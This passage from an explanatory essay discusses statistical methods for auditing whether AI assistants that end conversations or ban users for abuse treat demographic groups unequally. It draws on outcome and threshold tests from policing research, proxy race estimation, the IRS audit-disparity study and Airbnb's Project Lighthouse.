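where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of disengagement in the two groups. The factor 7.85 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the gap. It also limits the risk of reporting a gap where none exists to 5%.

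| Rate in one group | Rate in the other | Conversations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | 1.5% | About 7,700 |
| 1.0% | 2.0% | About 2,300 |
| 25% | 35% | About 330 |

The last row is more typical of abusive scripts, because some models disengage often after them. Guey and colleagues had 48 abusive conversations per model, enough to distinguish a model that never left from one that left half the time. If one group's disengagement rate was 25%, an auditor with 48 conversations per group could reliably detect a higher rate in the other group only if it was above 50%.

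Detecting a difference between disengagement rates of 1.0% and 1.5% takes about 15,400 conversations in total, or 77,000 user messages if each script has five. Running that many is practical only with software.

These figures assume that the gap is the same in every script. If an auditor runs one script 7,700 times, the result mostly reflects that script. Suppose the gap averages half a percentage point but varies between scripts with a standard deviation of one point. With 7,700 conversations per group spread over 20 scripts, the chance of detecting the gap falls from 80% to about 42%. With 200 scripts it is about 74%, so writing more scripts can help more than repeating the same ones.

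An auditor who finds no gap should report how large a gap the test could have missed. If the assistant disengages from 1% of 2,300 conversations in each group, the true difference could still be almost 0.6 percentage points in either direction. Testing many things at once can also produce false gaps. Five groups and four outcomes make 20 comparisons, and on average one will look significant at the 5% level by chance, even if the assistant treats everyone equally.

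### What outsiders can't see

A new account has no history, so a matched test won't reveal whether a company treats people differently because of earlier flags. Auditors could spend several weeks building matched histories, but they still wouldn't see the hostility scores or know which facts the company had stored.

They would also struggle to tell why an assistant disengaged. If it kept ending civil conversations in one dialect, it might have misread the messages as abuse or predicted abuse that hadn't happened. The published policies describe disengagement only in response to conduct, but the user's experience would be the same either way.

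A matched test also can't show how many real people lose service, because the auditor chooses what the invented users say. An assistant could fail on scripts with reclaimed slurs that few users type, or pass every script and still fail in cases the auditor didn't think to test.

### Comparing how often flags are right

The operator can answer some of these questions with its records. The simplest method, which researchers call a benchmark test, compares how often the system flags each group. But groups may differ in relevant ways that the auditor can't see. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) gives the example of police who search evasive drivers. If evasiveness does suggest that a driver is carrying contraband, and drivers in one group are more often evasive, search rates can differ without discrimination.

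The economist Gary Becker proposed an outcome test for discrimination, which compares how often decisions turn out to be right for each group. If a bank lends only to exceptionally reliable minority applicants, they will repay more often than its white borrowers. Because a hostility flag is a penalty rather than a benefit, the warning sign is a lower rate of correct decisions instead of a higher one. If flagged users in Group Y turn out to be abusive less often than those in Group X, the company may be accepting weaker evidence against Group Y.

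*Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Knowles, Persico and Todd, 2001) applied this idea to police searches in Maryland. An earlier version of the paper reported 1,582 searches, 63% of them of Black motorists. Police found drugs on 34% of the Black motorists they searched, 32% of the white ones and 11% of the Hispanic ones. The difference between the Black and white rates was not statistically significant, so the researchers concluded that the searches were consistent with no prejudice against Black motorists. By the same test, the low rate for Hispanic motorists suggests that police searched them on weaker evidence.

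This conclusion depends on how drivers and police respond to each other. In the model, drivers weigh the benefit of carrying drugs against the risk of a search, and police search wherever they expect to find the most drugs. If one group carried more, police would search it more, which would deter carrying until searches of both groups succeeded equally often. Critics object that this requires drivers to know exactly how likely a search is, and *A New Look at Racial Profiling* (Antonovics and Knight, 2005) shows that the test isn't robust to other assumptions. The model fits assistants even less well, because users may not know that a hostility score exists.

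### Unequal precision under one rule

Without that kind of adjustment, precision can differ between groups even when the company treats everyone by the same rule. Suppose a company flags anyone whose risk of being abusive is at least 50%, and each group has 1,000 users:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk users | 900 at 5% | 800 at 5% |
| Higher-risk users | 100 at 95% | 200 at 60% |
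| Share flagged | 10% | 20% |
| Precision | 95% | 60% |

The company's threshold is 50% for both groups, but an outcome test would suggest that it accepts weaker evidence against Group B. This is the infra-marginality problem again, and it arises here because Group A's flagged users are further above the threshold.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, suggest comparing groups on both flag rates and precision. They prove that at least one of the two comparisons must point in the right direction if the share of people at each risk level who belong to a given group either only rises or only falls as risk increases. Under that condition, an auditor can trust the two comparisons when they agree. They found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, bar exams, bail and police searches. Applying the method to 2.8 million police stops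 in California, they found evidence of widespread discrimination against Black and Hispanic people.

In the table, both comparisons wrongly suggest discrimination against Group B. The condition fails because Group B makes up 47% of the users at 5% risk, all of those at 60% and none of those at 95%. Gaebler and Goel expect the condition to hold when members of both groups are about equally hard to judge. If a classifier often misreads one dialect, the test may therefore be unreliable for the group the auditor is worried about.

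Group B has grounds for complaint even though the company applies the same threshold to both groups. The system wrongly flags 80 of Group B's civil users and only 5 of Group A's. The signal works much worse for Group B, which is a reason to improve it or use a milder response.

### Estimating the threshold itself

A more direct approach is to estimate how much evidence the decision-maker required for each group. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) presents a threshold test that does this for police searches. For each race and police department, the researchers knew how often officers searched drivers and how often those searches found something. They needed to estimate the group's average risk, how widely that risk varied, and the threshold for a search.

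Two observed numbers can't determine three unknown ones. So Simoiu and colleagues assumed that a group's average risk depends on one quantity for its race and another for the department, and made a similar assumption about how widely risk varies. This allowed them to use patterns across 100 departments to separate risk from thresholds. They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina:

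| Driver | Searched | Contraband found when searched | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Searches of Black and white drivers found contraband at similar rates, but officers seem to have searched Black drivers at about half the level of suspicion they required for white drivers. In Raleigh, the two methods gave opposite results. Searches of Black drivers found contraband more often than searches of white drivers (16% against 13%), which an outcome test would treat as bias against white drivers. But the estimated search thresholds were lower for Black drivers (6% against 9%), which suggests bias against them.

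Simoiu and colleagues give reasons to trust the threshold test in Raleigh, including that contraband may have been in plain view more often when officers there stopped Black drivers. But they acknowledge that it is hard to be sure. Gaebler and Goel warn that the data alone don't determine the test's estimates, so the estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) adds that the test requires considerable statistical knowledge.

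An AI company that uses hostility scores has an easier option. It already knows its threshold, so it only needs to check whether scores near that threshold are calibrated. Suppose the system closes conversations that score above 0.80. Those that score between 0.75 and 0.80 continue, so the company can see how many become abusive. If 75% do in Group X and only 50% in Group Y, the system is effectively holding Group Y to a lower threshold. Police departments can't do this because an officer's suspicion isn't recorded as a number. A company whose language model follows written instructions without producing a score can't do it either, so it might need a threshold test, with products or countries in place of police departments.

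### Letting some flagged conversations continue

Checking conversations that score just below the threshold won't reveal mistakes at the highest scores, where a reclaimed slur might put a friendly message. If the system closes all the highest-scoring conversations, the company never learns which would have stayed civil (the selective labels problem).

Before launch, the company can have the system record which conversations it would have closed, without closing them, and then check every prediction against what happened. After launch, the company can let a random sample of flagged conversations continue. The sample has to be random because moderators who chose which conversations to spare would probably choose the ones that looked harmless. The company should also hide the flag from the assistant, which might otherwise become curt and provoke the predicted abuse.

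In the earlier illustration, a system flagged 14,450 of a million conversations, and 31% of the flags were right. If a random 10% of the flagged conversations continued, the company would have 1,445 outcomes, enough to estimate overall precision quite closely. But if Group Y received a tenth of the flags, the company would have only about 145 outcomes for that group and could estimate precision for that group only to within 7.5 percentage points. Narrowing this to 3 points would require more than six million conversations, or letting a larger random share of flagged conversations continue.

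The ethical risk of these trials depends on what might happen in the conversations that continue. In a private chat, the risk is usually small because the assistant can still disengage once the abuse begins. Most users in the sample would be civil people who kept a service they would otherwise have lost. The company should exclude conversations that suggest danger to someone, and say publicly that it has not checked this part of the system in this way. It should also disclose the trials to users in its terms.

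The U.S. Internal Revenue Service (IRS) picks some taxpayers at random and examines their returns almost line by line, to learn about errors that its usual selection would miss. These audits burden people who may have done nothing wrong. Random continuation serves the same purpose without that burden, since it lets some users continue when the system would otherwise have disengaged.

None of this is necessary when an assistant disengages because a user has already been abusive, since the company can have reviewers read a sample of the closed conversations.

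### Reviewers who don't know the group

Reviewers still have to decide which conversations were abusive, and biased reviewers could make a biased system look accurate. They should see a mix of flagged and unflagged conversations, without the hostility score, the system's decision, or the user's name and location.

Dialect is hard to hide from reviewers because removing it means rewriting the messages, which could add or remove an insult. Hiding it may also make reviewers' judgments worse, as Sap and colleagues' experiment with crowd workers suggests. It seems better to use reviewers who speak the dialect and then test them with pairs of messages that are equally rude but differ in dialect. If they rate the two messages differently, the company will know that its labels are unreliable before it uses them to compare groups.

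### When nobody has recorded the group

Most assistants don't ask users their race or whether they have a disability. American lenders have a similar problem, because the law forbids them to collect data on race for most loans other than mortgages. Auditors often estimate a borrower's race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses census data on surnames and places of residence to calculate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) reports that a federal agency used such estimates in a case that led to a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

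Turning each probability into a definite label can badly distort the result. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a bank that approves everyone in a rich neighborhood and nobody in a poor one. The rich neighborhood has 70 residents from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged group, and the poor one has the reverse. The true approval rates for the two groups are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group in their neighborhood will get 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

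Chen and colleagues propose counting each person fractionally instead. For a company studying flags, the estimate would be

estimated flag rate for a group = Σ(probability of membership × flag) ÷ Σ(probability of membership),

where "flag" is 1 for a flagged user and 0 for anyone else. In the bank example, everyone in the rich neighborhood counts as 0.7 of a person in the advantaged group and 0.3 in the other, and the method gives the correct gap of 40 points.

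The estimate is correct there because approval depends only on the neighborhood. More generally, it is correct if group membership is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same name and address. Chen and colleagues tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications for which race was known, using only location to estimate race. Definite labels exaggerated the racial gaps, and fractional counting understated them.

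An AI company would probably understate the gap too, even without manipulating anything, if its classifier mislabeled African American English as abusive. Black users would be more likely than other users with the same surname and neighborhood to write in the dialect, and so to be flagged. Fractional counting would attribute some of their flags to their white neighbors.

Kallus and colleagues conclude that an auditor with only this kind of information usually can't determine the gap and can only calculate a range of gaps that fit the data. Suppose 100 users live in an area, 30 of them in Group Y, and the system flags 10 people there. If all 10 are in Group Y, Group Y's flag rate is 33% and everyone else's is zero. If none are, Group Y's rate is zero and everyone else's is 14%. Better proxies narrow the range, and Kallus and colleagues show how to calculate similar ranges for error rates and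 precision.

### The study of U.S. tax audits

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analyzed about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits for 2014. The IRS doesn't know taxpayers' race, so the researchers used each taxpayer's first name, surname and neighborhood to estimate the probability that they were Black.

For these data, the ranges that Kallus and colleagues recommend were so wide that they couldn't show which group the IRS audited more. Elzayn and colleagues got a narrower range from two estimates. One used fractional counting. The other fitted a straight line through audit rates at different probabilities of being Black, then compared the two ends. They proved that the true gap lies between the estimates if two patterns hold:

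- Among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, those who are Black face more audits.
- Among taxpayers of the same race, those with a higher estimated probability of being Black face more audits.

To check these patterns, the researchers matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records in North Carolina, where most voters had stated their race, and both patterns held. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points when the overall audit rate was 0.54%.

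They then used nearly 72,000 random audits to investigate the cause. Much of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low- and middle-income workers. The IRS had focused on finding people who overclaimed credits. If it had instead selected claimants to find the most unpaid tax overall, it would have audited Black claimants less often than other claimants.

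An AI company should check what its system predicts. A score for a toxic tone and a score for explicit threats could both be called hostility scores, but they might flag very different people. If the company finds a gap between groups, it should try changing the prediction target before concluding that the groups behave differently.

Outside researchers did much of this work with the government's cooperation. Stanford HAI (2023), Stanford University's institute for AI research, explains that President Biden issued an executive order requiring agencies to assess racial equity. Treasury economists then worked with a Stanford team, which analyzed anonymized tax returns. An AI company could similarly give outside researchers access to anonymized data.

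### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Edelman and colleagues had tested Airbnb's hosts from outside, and in 2020 the company began measuring racial gaps itself. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. Airbnb sends guests' first names and profile photos to an outside partner, which records what race each guest appears to be. Perceived race makes sense here because hosts can discriminate only on what they perceive.

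Airbnb then analyzes the results without linking them to accounts. It groups or removes details so that each record matches several others, which makes it hard to tell which one belongs to a particular guest. It also alters some race labels so that matching records don't all have the same one. Otherwise, anyone who knew which set of records a guest was in would also learn the guest's race label. These protections make the smallest gap that Airbnb can reliably detect up to 20% larger. Offsetting a 20% increase would take about 44% more data (1.2² = 1.44).

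Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) reports how often guests successfully booked the place they had chosen:

| Year | Guests perceived to be Black | Guests perceived to be white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 91.4% | 94.1% | 2.7 points |
| 2023 | 94.8% | 96.2% | 1.4 points |

The 2021 figures came from a random sample of 750,000 requests, according to Fortune (2022). Airbnb attributes the improvement partly to letting more guests book without a host's approval and partly to making pending requests more prominent for hosts.

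The gap nearly halved, but the ratio of the two groups' booking failure rates fell only a little, because both groups benefited from the changes. In 2021, guests perceived to be Black failed to get their booking 1.46 times as often as guests perceived to be white (8.6% against 5.9%). In 2023, they failed 1.37 times as often (5.2% against 3.8%). A company that reports only how many conversations its assistant keeps open could give an equally flattering impression, so it should also report how many the assistant ends.

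Bloomston, Burke and colleagues (2025) continued the work in a further paper. Airbnb has also released its anonymization software under a free license as *Project Lighthouse Anonymize* (Bloomston, 2026), so another company could build on it.

An assistant reads text rather than photos, so an AI company could have a partner label the dialect of a sample of messages. Dialect labels would be more relevant than race guessed from a surname if the concern is that the system misreads a dialect. But a conversation can reveal far more about someone to the partner than a first name and a photo.

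### The privacy objection

The strongest reason not to collect group data is that somebody might use it to discriminate. Leaking a list of users' race or disabilities would do more harm than closing many chats. Labels can also be wrong or offensive, and Partnership on AI's *Risks to Communities* warns that collecting demographic data can mean treating crude categories as natural facts and ignoring how they change over time and between places.

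But a company that collects no data about group membership can't discover that its system is excluding a group. Airbnb shows that a company can study a gap between groups without storing a race label on each account. Privacy protections like this work less well for small groups, because the records easiest to identify are also most likely to be merged or removed. People with Tourette syndrome, for instance, might disappear from the analysis.

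Matched conversations are a good first step because they require no information about real users. For small groups, a company could pay volunteers to test the assistant or to share past conversations, as Zaman and Garimella's participants did. Volunteers aren't typical of all users, but they can reveal a serious fault.

A company has a stronger case for estimating real users' group membership when it bans accounts or acts on forecasts than when it closes chats that anyone can reopen. Even with the stronger case, it should label only a sample of users, give the labels to an outside partner, and delete them after the analysis. It shouldn't let the assistant guess users' race and store the guesses.

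### What operators should publish

An operator that ends conversations or bans users for abuse should publish:

- The number and share of conversations it ends, with soft withdrawals and account bans counted separately.
- Whether it acts only on conduct or also on forecasts.
- The share of non-abusive conversations it wrongly ends and the precision of its flags, with an explanation of who judged them.
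- The same figures for each group it can study, with ranges where it had to estimate membership.
- The scripts and results of its matched-conversation tests, including tests that found no gap.
- The number of appeals against disengagement for abuse, and how many succeeded.

A published audit can leave out the exact threshold and the features behind a score, because those details would help people evade the system. The IRS keeps similar details confidential, but Elzayn and colleagues could still publish the size of the racial gap in tax audit rates.

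Anthropic publishes totals for banned accounts, appeals and overturned bans. Because these totals combine every kind of violation, auditors can't use them to work out how many people lost access for being abusive, or whether those people were disproportionately from one group. The figures for the first half of 2026 also predate the rule against cruelty to Claude.
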